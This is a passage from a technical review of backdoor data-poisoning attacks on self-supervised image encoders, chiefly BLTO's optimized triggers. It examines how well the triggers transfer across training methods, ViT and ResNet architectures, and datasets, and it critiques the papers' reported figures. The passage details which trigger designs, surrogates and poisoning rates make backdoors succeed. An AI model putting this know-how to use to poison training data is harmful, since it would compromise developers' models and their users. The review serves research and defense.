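| ImageNet-100 | SSL-Backdoor | 6.20% | 13.86% | 13.10% |

In five of the six transfer tests, BLTO had a higher attack success rate on SimCLR or BYOL than on SimSiam, the method used to optimize its trigger. The rate averaged 94.1% across the six tests, compared with 89.8% for the three SimSiam victims. Poisoning lowered the clean accuracy of the SimCLR and BYOL victims by at most 0.32 percentage points.

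SimSiam encoders may be harder to attack in general, and an experiment with a single surrogate method can't separate that from the effect of a mismatch between surrogate and victim. It therefore doesn't show that changing the method helps the attacker.

On CIFAR-10, BLTO's results vary about as much across victims as those of CTRL, which uses a fixed trigger. The gap between the best and worst victim is 10.2 points for BLTO and 10.9 for CTRL, though BLTO's scores are much higher. BLTO's results are clearly more even on CIFAR-100, with a gap of 5.9 points against CTRL's 32.2. On ImageNet-100, BLTO's scores are so close to 100% that they have little room to differ.

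### Changing the surrogate as well

In the second experiment, Sun and colleagues also tuned triggers on BYOL and SimCLR surrogates, and tested each trigger on all three methods. They used only CIFAR-10, with "truck" as the target class. Bold figures mark pairs in which the surrogate and victim use the same method, and the averages are calculated from the paper's nine results.

| Surrogate | SimCLR victim | BYOL victim | SimSiam victim | Average |
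|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimSiam | 91.27% | 94.78% | **84.63%** | 90.2% |
| BYOL | 71.95% | **76.40%** | 74.08% | 74.1% |
| SimCLR | **91.45%** | 78.58% | 87.62% | 85.9% |
| Average | 84.9% | 83.3% | 82.1% | 83.4% |

The three matched pairs average 84.16% and the six mismatched pairs 83.05%. Each method appears equally often as surrogate and as victim within each group, so a strong surrogate or a weak victim can't bias the comparison. The result also doesn't depend on the weak BYOL surrogate, since without BYOL in either role, matched pairs average 88.0% and mismatched pairs 89.4%.

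The choice of surrogate matters much more than the victim's method. Averages range from 74.1% to 90.2% across surrogates, but only from 82.1% to 84.9% across victims. Against a BYOL victim, a BYOL surrogate did worst (76.40%) and a SimSiam surrogate did best (94.78%). The matching surrogate was the best choice only for the SimCLR victim, by 0.18 points. Using an unusual method therefore gives a defender little protection against an attacker with a good surrogate, at least among methods of this kind.

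Whether a method uses negative examples, as only SimCLR does here, also seems to matter little. The four mismatched pairs that include SimCLR average 82.4%, compared with 84.4% for the two that don't.

However, nine results with one target class aren't enough to rank the surrogate methods. Each row appears to use a single trigger generator, so differences between rows could come from the particular generator as well as the method. The BYOL run may have been unlucky, or BLTO's alternating updates may work poorly with BYOL's slow-moving target network. Distinguishing these explanations would require several generators per surrogate method.

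The paper also doesn't measure how much the results vary between runs. Sampling error from the 10,000 test images is only about 0.4 points, but retraining the victim or the generator could change the result by much more. Elsewhere, the paper reports a success rate of 97.17% instead of 94.78% for the SimSiam surrogate and BYOL victim. This could be a second run or a typing error, but the difference of 2.4 points is larger than the 1.1 points between matched and mismatched pairs. The success rate for a SimCLR victim also ranged from 89.39% to 92.54% when its batch size or learning rate changed.

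The matrix shows no sizable penalty for a mismatch among these three methods, but a penalty of a few points could easily go undetected. The scores are also similar across victims, as one would expect if the trigger worked partly as an adversarial perturbation.

### The MoCo result and two interchanged tables

Sun and colleagues tested a fourth victim method, MoCo, with a trigger tuned on SimSiam. As discussed above, the preprint's appendix appears to have interchanged the contents of two tables, one for attacks on MoCo and one for SimCLR's temperature setting. With the contents swapped back, the MoCo results on CIFAR-10 are:

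| Attack on the MoCo victim | Clean accuracy | ASR |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90.38% | 10.18% |
| SSL-Backdoor | 89.97% | 12.22% |
| CTRL | 90.07% | 26.81% |
| BLTO | 90.14% | 81.92% |

The printed arrangement contradicts the rest of the paper. It would give BLTO a success rate of 12.22% against SimCLR at a temperature of 0.2, but the main experiment reports 91.27% at that temperature, which is the paper's default. It would also give SSL-Backdoor 91.27% and CTRL 95.54% on MoCo, but Dai and colleagues later measured about 13% and 10% for those attacks on MoCo v2. Their rerun of BLTO scored between 90.8% and 92.8% on all four methods.

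The swap is therefore very likely, but it is still an inference. Anyone who wants to cite the 81.92% can first check it against the ICLR 2024 proceedings version or rerun the public code.

On the corrected reading, MoCo is the hardest of the four victims for a trigger tuned on SimSiam, but the trigger does only 2.7 points worse on MoCo than on SimSiam itself. MoCo and SimCLR both use negative examples, yet their results differ by more than 9 points, which is another sign that using negatives does not determine how well the trigger transfers.

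### Triggers that transfer unevenly

Triggers that resemble the target class do not all work equally well across victims. Two of them, BLTO without surrogate training and Narcissus, are weaker than full BLTO, which suggests that BLTO's results depend partly on how it optimizes the trigger.

| Trigger (CIFAR-10) | SimCLR victim | BYOL victim | SimSiam victim | Best minus worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
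| Full BLTO | 91.27% | 97.17% | 84.63% | 12.5 points |
| BLTO without surrogate training | 71.98% | 60.13% | 17.44% | 54.5 points |
| BLTO without generator tuning | 12.84% | 11.97% | 12.01% | 0.9 points |
| Narcissus | 73.01% | 58.64% | 3.48% | 69.5 points |

The third row is a control. An untuned generator also makes faint changes to the images, but poisoning with them leaves the success rate barely above the 10% expected by chance, so pairing a faint change with trucks is not enough to create a backdoor.

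The second and fourth rows show similar results from very different triggers. BLTO's generator adapts a faint change to each image, while Narcissus adds one universal pattern to all of them, which can be four times as strong. Both reach a little over 70% on SimCLR and about 60% on BYOL, and both fail on SimSiam. Neither trigger was tuned on an encoder that was being trained on poisoned images.

Narcissus's 3.48% on SimSiam is below chance. If Sun and colleagues included target-class images in this figure, as they seem to do elsewhere, at most 348 of those 1,000 images kept their correct label once the trigger was added. The trigger must then have pushed most of them toward other classes, which is worse for the attacker than having no effect.

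Training the surrogate on poisoned data raises BLTO's success by 19 points on SimCLR, 37 on BYOL and 67 on SimSiam. The gain is largest on SimSiam, the surrogate's own method, but probably not because the generator learns something specific to SimSiam. In the matrix, triggers tuned on SimCLR and BYOL surrogates reached 87.62% and 74.08% on SimSiam victims, far above the 17.44% without surrogate training. SimSiam seems hard to attack with triggers tuned without self-supervised training, and training the surrogate with any of the three methods mostly overcomes this difficulty.

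This is the best evidence in the paper for Sun and colleagues' central hypothesis, that a trigger that survives training with one method is more likely to survive training with others. The evidence would be stronger with the same ablation for SimCLR and BYOL surrogates, and with several runs of each.

### How well alignment and uniformity explain the pattern

Sun and colleagues attribute transfer to the methods' shared reliance on alignment, which helps the backdoor, and uniformity, which works against it. If so, a trigger that stays close to the target class under one method's version of alignment and uniformity should also do so under another's. They add that uniformity penalizes BLTO's poisoned images less because the trigger varies with the image.

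The small difference between matched and mismatched pairs fits this account, as does the benefit of training the surrogate. The temperature results allow a more specific test. For view i and two negatives k and m in SimCLR's loss, the temperature τ sets the relative strength of the push:

$$\frac{\text{push away from } k}{\text{push away from } m} = \exp\!\left(\frac{\mathrm{sim}(z_i,z_k)-\mathrm{sim}(z_i,z_m)}{\tau}\right)$$

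Suppose k's similarity to i is 0.3 higher than m's. Training then pushes k away from i about 20 times as strongly as m at a temperature of 0.1, but only about 1.5 times as strongly at 0.8. Poisoned trucks should be among one another's most similar negatives, since they share both an object and a trigger. So if uniformity works against the backdoor, a low temperature should weaken the backdoor.

| SimCLR victim's temperature | 0.1 | 0.2 (default) | 0.5 | 0.8 |
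|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | 85.41% | 90.10% | 90.03% | 89.42% |
| BLTO's ASR | 90.88% | 91.27% | 95.54% | 96.84% |

If the tables are swapped back, the results move in the predicted direction. The rise from 91.27% to 96.84% is hard to attribute to differences in the encoder's overall quality, because clean accuracy hardly changes between temperatures of 0.2 and 0.8. However, the effect is small, and temperature may also change how the trigger acts on a clean encoder.

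The account is less accurate at predicting which victims are hard to attack. Narcissus puts an identical pattern on every image, so it should work worst when training explicitly pushes similar images apart. Of the three victims, only SimCLR is trained this way, yet Narcissus worked best on it. SSL-Backdoor also uses an identical patch, and on CIFAR-10 it did better on SimCLR (20.81%) than on SimSiam (12.89%).

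One possible explanation for SimSiam's resistance to Narcissus is that its stop-gradient spreads images out even more effectively than SimCLR's negatives do. Sun and colleagues' measurements of the two losses show the same pattern for BYOL and SimSiam as for SimCLR, but they don't settle whether this explanation is right, because they compare attacks within each method. Testing it would require comparing methods under the same attack.

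The ablation poses another problem for the emphasis on image-dependent triggers. Without surrogate training, BLTO's generator still adapts the trigger to each image, but it fails on SimSiam. Variation between images may help, but it can't be the main reason the full trigger transfers. The account also doesn't explain why the BYOL surrogate performs poorly. It reasonably describes why backdoors can transfer between these methods, but it can't yet be used to predict the success rate on a new one.

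### Methods that do not match views

If triggers transfer because victims align two views of each image, methods without that step should resist them. Saha and colleagues predicted this for fixed patches, and their tests on Jigsaw and RotNet agreed. One weakness was that the downstream classifiers for those two methods were only about 20% accurate when trained on 1% of the labels. With 10% of the labels, accuracy roughly doubled, but the patch still produced no more false positives than on clean encoders:

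| Method (10% of labels) | Clean accuracy, poisoned encoder | False positives, clean encoder | False positives, poisoned encoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| MoCo v2 | 61.6% | 19 | 606 |
| BYOL | 72.7% | 17 | 1,872 |
| Jigsaw | 35.1% | 48 | 46 |
| RotNet | 40.6% | 35 | 32 |

The false positives are averages over ten pairings of trigger and target class, on 5,000 triggered images from ImageNet-100.

Poisoning reduced the RotNet encoder's accuracy on triggered images to 26.6%, compared with 34.6% for a clean encoder, but the additional errors did not favor the target class. A colored patch that turns with the image may reveal the rotation angle that RotNet is trained to predict. The encoder could then learn to detect the patch without associating it with the object beside it.

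Masked autoencoders (MAE) are a more important case because they produce much better features. An MAE hides part of each image, typically 75%, and trains the encoder by having a second network reconstruct the missing pixels. In Saha and colleagues' test, poisoning raised the average number of false positives from 13 to 82, far less than with MoCo v2 or BYOL. They cautioned that the difference might not be due to the method. They had fine-tuned the whole MAE encoder on labeled images instead of freezing it, which can weaken a backdoor. They had also used a vision transformer (ViT), which processes an image as a sequence of small patches, whereas the other victims were ResNets.

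*Defending Against Patch-based Backdoor Attacks on Self-Supervised Learning* (2023) provides a closer comparison, since it includes a poisoned transformer of the same size trained with MoCo v3, a view-matching method. Fine-tuning this encoder on labeled data reduced its false positives from 1,709 to 686, so fine-tuning removes much of the effect. A poisoned MAE, fine-tuned on 1% of the labels, produced only 98 false positives. The MoCo figure apparently averages ten target classes and the MAE figure four, but that alone is unlikely to explain a sevenfold difference, so MAE seems to resist a single small patch.

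That resistance depends on the trigger. In *Backdoor Attacks in the Supply Chain of Masked Image Modeling*, Shen, He and colleagues (2022) poisoned the pretraining data of MAE and of a related method, CAE, which predicts coded descriptions of the hidden patches. They trained only a classification layer on top of the encoder, so fine-tuning of the encoder did not affect the results. A single patch at a random position raised the attack's success rate over a clean model by 2.83 points on CIFAR-10 and 13.78 points on STL-10, another dataset of ten object classes. With nine copies of the patch spread over each image, the success rate reached 98.89% on CIFAR-10 and 97.74% on STL-10.

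Shen and colleagues attribute the difference to masking, which often hides a lone patch during training. This fits the results, but the trigger's design also mattered, since plain white patches reached only 7.19% on STL-10. A backdoor does not require view matching. An encoder reconstructing the hidden part of a truck can use any visible clue that the image shows a truck, including a trigger that appears only on trucks. Saha and colleagues' prediction therefore holds for Jigsaw, RotNet and small patches on MAE, but not for masked-image methods in general.

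None of these tests used an optimized trigger, and the published tests of BLTO by Sun et al., Dai et al. and Chen et al. all used view-matching victims. It is therefore unknown how well a trigger tuned on SimSiam would work on an MAE. BLTO's trigger covers the whole image, which should help it survive masking. Zhuang, Xia and Li (2023) found in *An Empirical Study of Backdoor Attacks on Masked Autoencoders* that an MAE is easier to attack with global triggers than with local ones.

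The trigger's faintness could, however, weaken the attack on an MAE. View matching can reward any feature that both views share, however little it changes the pixels. An MAE's loss measures errors in the reconstructed pixels. With pixel values scaled from 0 to 1, a change of at most 8 out of 255 adds a squared error of no more than about 0.001, so the encoder loses very little by ignoring the trigger. Zhuang and colleagues also found that how strongly a trigger is blended into the image has a large effect on MAE, so a success rate measured on SimCLR or BYOL is a poor guide to success against an MAE.

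## When the victim uses a different network architecture

An attacker also has to choose a surrogate network without knowing which network the victim will train. In the BLTO paper's tests, this choice hardly mattered as long as both networks were convolutional. The success rate was clearly lower in the only test on a vision transformer, but one result isn't enough to explain why. Many of the encoders developers now download are transformers, and there is very little evidence about how optimized triggers work on them.

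### Eight convolutional networks on CIFAR-10

A convolutional network slides small filters over an image, so each value in its early layers depends only on a small neighborhood of pixels. Sun and colleagues tuned a trigger on a ResNet-18 surrogate trained with SimSiam, then tested it on victims trained with SimCLR. The victims used eight convolutional networks, including three compact designs (MobileNet-V2, ShuffleNet-V2 and SqueezeNet). Because even the ResNet-18 victim differs from the surrogate in training method, comparing the other victims with it isolates the effect of architecture.

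| Victim's network | Clean accuracy without poisoning | Clean accuracy with poisoning | ASR | Difference from ResNet-18's ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 90.13% | 90.10% | 91.27% | – |
| ResNet-34 | 90.71% | 90.75% | 90.65% | −0.62 points |
| ResNet-50 | 90.86% | 90.81% | 90.75% | −0.52 points |
| MobileNet-V2 | 81.34% | 81.47% | 91.49% | +0.22 points |
| ShuffleNet-V2 | 87.91% | 87.83% | 87.52% | −3.75 points |
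| SqueezeNet | 79.12% | 79.09% | 88.93% | −2.34 points |
| RegNetX | 87.71% | 87.50% | 93.42% | +2.15 points |
| RegNetY | 89.39% | 89.31% | 86.75% | −4.52 points |

The seven other networks average 89.9%, 1.3 points below ResNet-18. The highest and lowest scores come from two closely related networks, RegNetX and RegNetY. RegNetY is essentially RegNetX with an added module that reweights feature channels. That module is unlikely to matter more than replacing a ResNet with a MobileNet, so much of the spread is probably variation between runs. The ResNet-18 result varies by about 3 points with the batch size and learning rate, and the paper gives a single result for each of the other networks.

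Less accurate encoders were not harder to attack. MobileNet-V2 and SqueezeNet classify only about 80% of ordinary images correctly, yet the trigger worked on about 90% of images for each. Across all eight networks, the correlation between unpoisoned accuracy and attack success rate (ASR) is 0.02.

The table has no results for CTRL or SSL-Backdoor, so it doesn't show whether an optimized trigger transfers to a different network better than a fixed one. There is also no test in the other direction, such as a trigger tuned on MobileNet-V2 and tested on a ResNet.

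A larger problem is that BLTO's clean-encoder rate on CIFAR-10 is disputed. If the rates are as high as those Chen and colleagues reported in the Noisy Alignment paper, they would account for most of every score in the table and nearly all of RegNetY's 86.75%. The results would then mainly show that an adversarial perturbation transfers between convolutional networks. Under either explanation, using an unusual convolutional network gives a defender little protection.

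### A ResNet trigger on a vision transformer

For ImageNet-100, Sun and colleagues tuned the trigger on a ResNet-34 and attacked a ViT-small/16, a fairly small vision transformer.

| Victim's network | Clean accuracy with poisoning | ASR | Triggered images that escaped the target class |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-34 | 71.33% | 96.45% | 3.55% |
| ViT-small/16 | 63.39% | 82.66% | 17.34% |

The success rate fell by 13.8 points, and almost five times as many images escaped the attack. With about 5,000 validation images, sampling error is only around half a point, too little to explain the drop. The paper doesn't name the transformer's training method, but the ResNet-34 figures are the same as those of the SimCLR victim in the main experiment, which suggests that both models were trained with SimCLR.

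The "16" in the transformer's name is the width in pixels of the squares into which it cuts the image. At the usual input size of 224 × 224 pixels, there are 196 squares, each with 16 × 16 × 3 = 768 color values. A linear layer converts each square into a vector called a token. The network then repeatedly updates the tokens by self-attention, which in its simplest form is

$$\text{new token}_i = \sum_{j} a_{ij}\,v_j, \qquad a_{ij} = \frac{\exp(q_i^{\top}k_j/\sqrt{d})}{\sum_{m}\exp(q_i^{\top}k_m/\sqrt{d})}$$

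Here q, k and v are vectors that the network computes from each token, and d is the length of q and k. The weight a_ij determines how much token j contributes to the output for token i. Every square can therefore influence every other from the first layer, whereas a ResNet combines information from distant parts of the image only after several layers.

Sun and colleagues don't explain the lower success rate. These differences suggest some possible reasons, but all of them are conjecture.

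The fixed grid of squares might weaken a trigger tuned on sliding filters. Suppose the trigger adds a pattern δ to one square, changing no color value by more than ε. For a row w of the linear layer's weights, the corresponding entry of the token changes by

$$|w^{\top}\delta| \le \varepsilon\,\|w\|_1$$

The change reaches this limit only if every color value moves by the full ε in the direction that matches the sign of its weight. A generator that learned from a ResNet's filters is not trained to produce this match. Random cropping also shifts and rescales the pattern relative to the grid, so the same pattern may produce quite different tokens in two views of a poisoned photo, whereas sliding filters respond to it in much the same way wherever it lands. However, a victim that trains on poisoned images can learn weights that detect the pattern, so the grid would be more likely to weaken a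 backdoor than to prevent it.

Global attention could make a trigger less or more effective. The network might give most weight to squares that show the object and little to a faint pattern in the background. It might also combine weak signals from all 196 squares, which would favor a trigger that covers the whole image, as BLTO's does. Attention doesn't make an encoder immune to backdoors, since a simple patch worked well on the transformer trained with MoCo v3 in the tests described above.

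The drop may also be due less to these mechanisms than to the quality of this particular encoder. Transformers build in fewer assumptions about images than convolutional networks and usually need more training data, and ImageNet-100 has only about 130,000 training images. If the encoder groups nautilus photos poorly, there is no compact region for it to map triggered images into. The CIFAR-10 results count somewhat against this explanation, because SqueezeNet was 11 points less accurate than ResNet-18 but its ASR was only 2.3 points lower. However, they are weak evidence about a transformer on ImageNet-100, since SqueezeNet is a convolutional network and CIFAR-10 is an easier dataset.

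The comparison also lacks a clean-encoder rate for either network, which is needed to calculate the size of the backdoor effect. If Chen and colleagues normalized by subtraction, their figures for a ResNet-18 trained with SimCLR on ImageNet-100 imply a clean-encoder rate of 17.2%. The table below uses that rate for the ResNet-34 and shows two possibilities for the transformer.

| Assumed clean-encoder rate for the transformer | Points added by poisoning, ResNet-34 | Points added by poisoning, transformer |
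|---|---|---|
| 1% (chance) | 79 | 82 |
| 17.2% (same as the ResNet) | 79 | 65 |

The published figures fit both cases. In the first, the backdoor transferred without loss and only the adversarial effect disappeared. In the second, the whole drop occurred because the backdoor became less successful.

Even with clean-encoder rates, one transformer result would not separate the effect of changing networks from any general resistance transformers have to this attack. Separating the two would require testing every pairing of a ResNet and a transformer as surrogate and victim, in a matrix like the one for self-supervised methods. Testing a few other convolutional victims on ImageNet-100 would also help, since Sun and colleagues tested no other change of network on that dataset.

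### Fixed triggers on transformers

Noisy Alignment uses a fixed colored patch and no surrogate model. Chen and colleagues compared its success rate on several architectures and concluded that the attack generalizes across them. Because the patch is fixed, these results can show whether different networks learn a backdoor, but not whether a trigger tuned on one network works on another.

The attack also reached an ASR of 93.1% on a CLIP model with a ViT-B/32 image encoder, trained from scratch for 50 epochs on about 50,000 captioned images. The model classified only 16.2% of ordinary ImageNet images correctly, so poor accuracy alone doesn't protect a transformer from the attack.

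This attack has an advantage over BLTO because the attacker supplies captions as well as images. Each poisoned image comes with a sentence describing the target class, such as "a photo of a dog", which provides much of the information a label would. The attack used 250 poisoned images out of 50,000, which is 0.5% of the training data, although the paper gives the figure as 0.05%.

Chen and colleagues also put several poisons designed for image-only training into CLIP's data. Attack success ranged from 59.3% for SIG, a wave-like pattern laid over the image, to 99.9% for SSL-Backdoor's patch, so the choice of trigger still matters on a transformer. They did not test BLTO.

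CTRL is the closest fixed counterpart to BLTO's faint, image-wide trigger. *DEFUSE* (Chen, Gui and colleagues, 2026) reports a 63.6% success rate for CTRL on a CLIP ViT-B/16, so a transformer can learn a faint, image-wide trigger. But the paper's CLIP experiments fine-tune OpenAI's pretrained model on a small poisoned dataset rather than poisoning the original training data.

### Optimized triggers on current transformer encoders

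DINO is a self-supervised method that developers commonly use with transformers. It trains a network to match the output of its own momentum copy on different crops of an image, without negative examples. Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *The Platonic Defense*, poisoned a DINO ViT-B/16 on the full ImageNet dataset with seven attacks, including BLTO. Without a defense, the attacks' success rates ranged from 94.44% to 100% and averaged 99.18%.

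BLTO's very high success rate on a transformer encoder trained with DINO doesn't establish that its trigger transferred. Because the threat model gives the attacker control of pretraining, the trigger could have been optimized on the DINO encoder itself rather than on a separate surrogate, and the main text doesn't specify which. An assessor would need to check the detailed attack settings or the code before counting the result as transfer.

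The scores are also surprisingly high for attacks that only poison data. CTRL is one of the seven, so it must have reached at least 94.44%. In the Noisy Alignment paper, which shares several authors, CTRL never exceeded 4.7% on ImageNet-100. DINO may be much easier to backdoor than the four methods in that paper, but stronger triggers, more poisoned images or greater control over training could also explain the difference.

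The defense's results are indirect evidence of how BLTO's trigger affects clean transformers. The defense runs each image through two trusted encoders, DINOv2 and SigLIP2, and corrects the suspect encoder's features to agree with theirs. This reduced the average success rate across attacks to 3.43%, and the highest rate for any attack was 18.15%. If BLTO's trigger alone had moved most images toward the target class in the trusted encoders, the corrected features would probably have moved the same way. The trigger therefore seems to have had little adversarial effect on DINOv2 and SigLIP2, assuming that both processed the triggered images, as the description of the method implies. Measuring the trigger's success rate on clean encoders directly would be more convincing.

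*DEFUSE* tests BLTO only on a ResNet-18. The optimized trigger in its transformer experiments comes from BadCLIP, in which the attacker controls the training. Therefore, neither BadCLIP's 88.9% on a CLIP ViT-B/32 nor BadVision's results are evidence of transfer to an unseen victim. *FIDA* (Chen, Yin and colleagues, 2026) describes a test of whether its attack on face encoders transfers across architectures, but it fine-tunes the backdoor into each of three convolutional networks separately.

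| Transformer victim | Optimized trigger tested in the BLTO, Noisy Alignment, Platonic Defense and DEFUSE papers | Evidence of transfer? |
|---|---|---|
| ViT-small/16 on ImageNet-100 | BLTO | Yes, from a ResNet-34 |
| DINO ViT-B/16 on ImageNet | BLTO | Unclear where the attacker tuned the trigger |
| CLIP ViT-B/16 and ViT-B/32 | BadCLIP | No, the attacker controls training |
| DINOv2 or later versions | None | No |
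| Masked autoencoders | None | No |
| Large transformers with poisoned web-scale pretraining | None | No |

Two of these papers use DINOv2, but only as a trusted encoder to help detect or repair backdoors in other encoders. Results for older methods don't establish how DINOv2 itself would respond to poisoning. Its training combines DINO's view matching, an objective it shares with the methods on which BLTO succeeds, with the prediction of hidden patches. Nobody in these papers tested BLTO on methods that predict hidden patches.

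The published tests also used far less data than the largest encoders are trained on. The ViT-small/16 test poisoned 1% of ImageNet-100, or about 1,300 images. OpenAI trained CLIP on 400 million image-text pairs, so poisoning 1% would take 4 million poisoned pairs. A high success rate at 1% of a small dataset doesn't show what effect a few thousand poisoned images would have in a dataset the size of CLIP's.

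## When the pretraining or downstream data differ

In BLTO's default test, the attacker tunes the trigger on the same images that the victim later trains on, and the downstream classifier sorts more images from the same dataset. A real attacker can't count on either condition. When Sun and colleagues relaxed parts of this setup, the attack success rate rose slightly. However, they didn't test a trigger tuned on one kind of image against a victim trained on another kind, a situation an outside attacker may well face.

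### Three ways the data can differ

Papers on these attacks use "distribution" for three comparisons between datasets. For example, the attacker might have CIFAR-10, the victim might train on web photos, and a customer might use the encoder to sort traffic camera images.

The surrogate's training data may differ from the victim's pretraining data. The generator has learned which faint changes make an encoder trained on CIFAR-10 represent an image like a truck, but an encoder trained on web photos may rely on other features.

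The poisoned images may differ from the rest of the pretraining set. The attacker adds the trigger to their own truck photos, and the encoder might associate the trigger with a feature of those photos, such as low resolution, more than with trucks in general.

The downstream data may differ from the pretraining data. Even if the encoder links the trigger to trucks, the attack works only if the customer's classifier has a truck class and the encoder maps trucks filmed by traffic cameras to the same region of feature space as the poisoned truck images.

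Moving the whole experiment to another dataset creates none of these mismatches. Other groups measured lower scores for BLTO on ImageNet-100, for example, but there the attacker's and the victim's data apparently changed together. The tests below each change a different combination:

| Test | Surrogate's data and victim's data | Poisoned images and the rest | Pretraining and downstream data |
|---|---|---|---|
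| BLTO, CIFAR-10 mixed with CIFAR-100 | Partly different | Partly different | Partly different |
| BLTO, STL-10 as the downstream task | Same | Same | Different photos, same target class |
| Noisy Alignment, target photos from outside | No surrogate | Different | Different |
| BLTO triggers on clean encoders | Different | No poisoned images | Same |

### Mixing CIFAR-10 with CIFAR-100

Sun and colleagues tuned a trigger on CIFAR-10, added it to CIFAR-10 images and put these into a pretraining set drawn from both CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. They varied the share of CIFAR-10 images, r, but kept the poisoned images at 1% of the whole set. The poisoned images therefore make up a growing part of the CIFAR-10 images as r falls. About a tenth of CIFAR-10 images are trucks, so in a class-balanced sample

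$$\frac{\text{poisoned images}}{\text{CIFAR-10 images}} = \frac{0.01}{r}, \qquad \frac{\text{poisoned images}}{\text{CIFAR-10 trucks}} = \frac{0.01}{r/10} = \frac{0.1}{r}$$

The last two columns of the table follow from this arithmetic.

| CIFAR-10 share of the set | Clean accuracy without poisoning | Clean accuracy with poisoning | ASR | CIFAR-10 images with the trigger | CIFAR-10 trucks with the trigger |
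|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 71.81% | 71.77% | 99.42% | 100% | 100% |
| 25% | 77.68% | 78.19% | 95.73% | 4% | 40% |
| 50% | 89.34% | 89.56% | 96.87% | 2% | 20% |
| 100% | 90.13% | 90.10% | 91.27% | 1% | 10% |

The attack poisons only images of the target class, trucks, and in the first row a class-balanced sample of CIFAR-10 would contain too few of them. Every CIFAR-10 image in that set must therefore be a truck with the trigger. In a set of 50,000 images, this would mean 500 poisoned trucks and 49,500 clean CIFAR-100 images.

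Sun and colleagues interpret the results as good transfer to unseen data. But the ASR is highest where the victim's data differ most from the attacker's, which suggests that something else in the experiment is helping the attack.

The most obvious possible explanation is the lack of clean trucks. In ordinary CIFAR-10, 4,500 of the 5,000 trucks have no trigger, so the encoder can learn what a truck looks like without it. When CIFAR-10 makes up only 1% of the data, the encoder sees CIFAR-10 trucks only with the trigger, although CIFAR-100 includes some pickup trucks. Dai and colleagues argue that clean images of the target class can interfere with learning a backdoor, and they offer this as the reason two attacks that build composite images failed in their tests.

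Other results count against this explanation. When Sun and colleagues poisoned every apple in CIFAR-100, the ASR on SimCLR was 90.38%, no higher than when they poisoned a tenth of the trucks in CIFAR-10. One of the two attacks that failed for Dai and colleagues comes from *PoisonedEncoder* (2022). That paper reports an average success rate of 96.54% for a patch trigger with "airplane" as the target, although the victim trained on CIFAR-10, which has thousands of clean airplanes.

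A weaker encoder might also be easier to attack, because if it has learned little about cats, a cat's features interfere less with the trigger's. This could contribute at a CIFAR-10 share of 1%, where clean accuracy is about 18 points lower than on pure CIFAR-10. It can't explain much of the rise from 91.27% to 96.87% at a share of 50%, where clean accuracy is almost unchanged. Variation between training runs could account for part of that rise.

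Training a victim on CIFAR-10 without its 4,500 clean trucks would help separate these explanations. If that victim reached an ASR near 99%, the high score in the mixed test would probably have little to do with CIFAR-100. The tester would also need the clean-encoder rate for each mixture, since the trigger may work differently on clean encoders trained on different data.

The generator's training images, the poisoned photos and, as the accuracy figures show, the test images all still came from CIFAR-10. CIFAR-100 is also a mild change, since it too consists of photos of everyday subjects at 32 × 32 resolution. The test therefore supports only the conclusion that the attacker doesn't have to match most of the victim's pretraining set, as long as the poisoned images still make up 1% of it. It doesn't show whether a trigger tuned on images from another dataset would work.

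### A new downstream dataset with the same target class

In another test, Sun and colleagues left the poisoned CIFAR-10 pretraining data alone and trained the downstream classifier on STL-10.

| Victim's method | Clean accuracy, CIFAR-10 task | Clean accuracy, STL-10 task | ASR, CIFAR-10 task | ASR, STL-10 task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimCLR | 90.10% | 76.73% | 91.27% | 94.74% |
| BYOL | 91.21% | 79.04% | 94.78% | 96.19% |
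| SimSiam | 90.18% | 80.47% | 84.63% | 87.55% |

On the new task, the attack success rate was 1.4 to 3.5 points higher, about as much as it varies when the victim's batch size or learning rate changes.

Nine of STL-10's ten classes, including "truck", also appear in CIFAR-10. Sun and colleagues describe the two datasets as totally different, with "no overlapping", which may be true of the photos. The classifier learns its truck class from new photos of trucks, and a reasonably good encoder should place these near the CIFAR-10 trucks. The result shows that a backdoor can survive a change of photos, but it doesn't show what happens when the downstream task has no trucks.

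### The dispute over matching data

Zhang and colleagues, who introduced INACTIVE, claim that BLTO and CTRL depend on the downstream data matching the pretraining data, and they present INACTIVE as having the advantage of not needing this match. The STL-10 results contradict the claim for BLTO, and Zhang and colleagues report no BLTO test to support it. Their comparison uses CIFAR-10 for both pretraining and the downstream task, and its BLTO scores are identical to those Sun and colleagues had published.

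They do report CTRL's trigger on six mismatched pairs of datasets, where its attack success rate averages 29.32%. However, they inserted the trigger with BadEncoder, which modifies a trained encoder, so the test doesn't measure what happens when CTRL poisons the training data. The test also lacks a matched pair for comparison, so the low average could come from combining CTRL's trigger with BadEncoder rather than from the mismatch. The six rates range from 3.32% to 97.95%, and the highest is for a severe mismatch, an encoder pretrained on CIFAR-10 and used to classify traffic signs.

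The *PoisonedEncoder* result is another counterexample to a general rule about poisoning attacks. Its 96.54% result was for an encoder pretrained on CIFAR-10, with STL-10 as the downstream task. The attacker knew the downstream task, however, and built the poisoned images from 50 STL-10 airplane photos.

Dai and colleagues provide independent evidence on BLTO. They poisoned CIFAR-10, trained encoders with four methods, and then trained downstream classifiers on STL-10 and on ImageNette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet. Their measure is not the ASR but

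$$\Delta = S' - S$$

where S′ is the average cosine similarity between the model's outputs for different triggered images, and S is the same average for clean images. A large Δ means that the trigger makes the outputs more alike. The averages below are over the four methods, using the classifier's predicted probabilities as outputs.

| Attack | CIFAR-10 task | STL-10 task | ImageNette task |
|---|---|---|---|
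| BLTO | 0.171 | 0.290 | 0.326 |
| CTRL | 0.211 | 0.076 | 0.059 |

BLTO's effect became stronger on the new tasks, while CTRL's fell by more than half, so Zhang and colleagues may be partly right about CTRL. Dai and colleagues suggest that BLTO's trigger is closely tied to the target class's own features, which the model retains when it adapts to a new task. ImageNette also has a class of garbage trucks, so both new tasks had a class that the triggered images could naturally be assigned to. Δ doesn't show whether the classifier chose that class, because Δ would be just as high if it labelled them all as ships.

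A narrower version of Zhang and colleagues' claim is correct, because an attacker can't make a classifier output "truck" if the classifier has no truck class. INACTIVE is similarly limited because its attacker needs reference images for each chosen downstream task and target class.

### Downstream tasks without the target class

A backdoor can still cause errors when the downstream dataset lacks its target class. Li and colleagues pretrained encoders on CIFAR-10 poisoned with CTRL, with a class such as "truck" as the target, then used CIFAR-100 as the downstream task. The classifiers tended to assign triggered images to related classes, such as "bus", "pickup truck" and "train". When they instead pretrained SimCLR encoders on poisoned CIFAR-100, the trigger lowered accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 55.7% to 20.5%.

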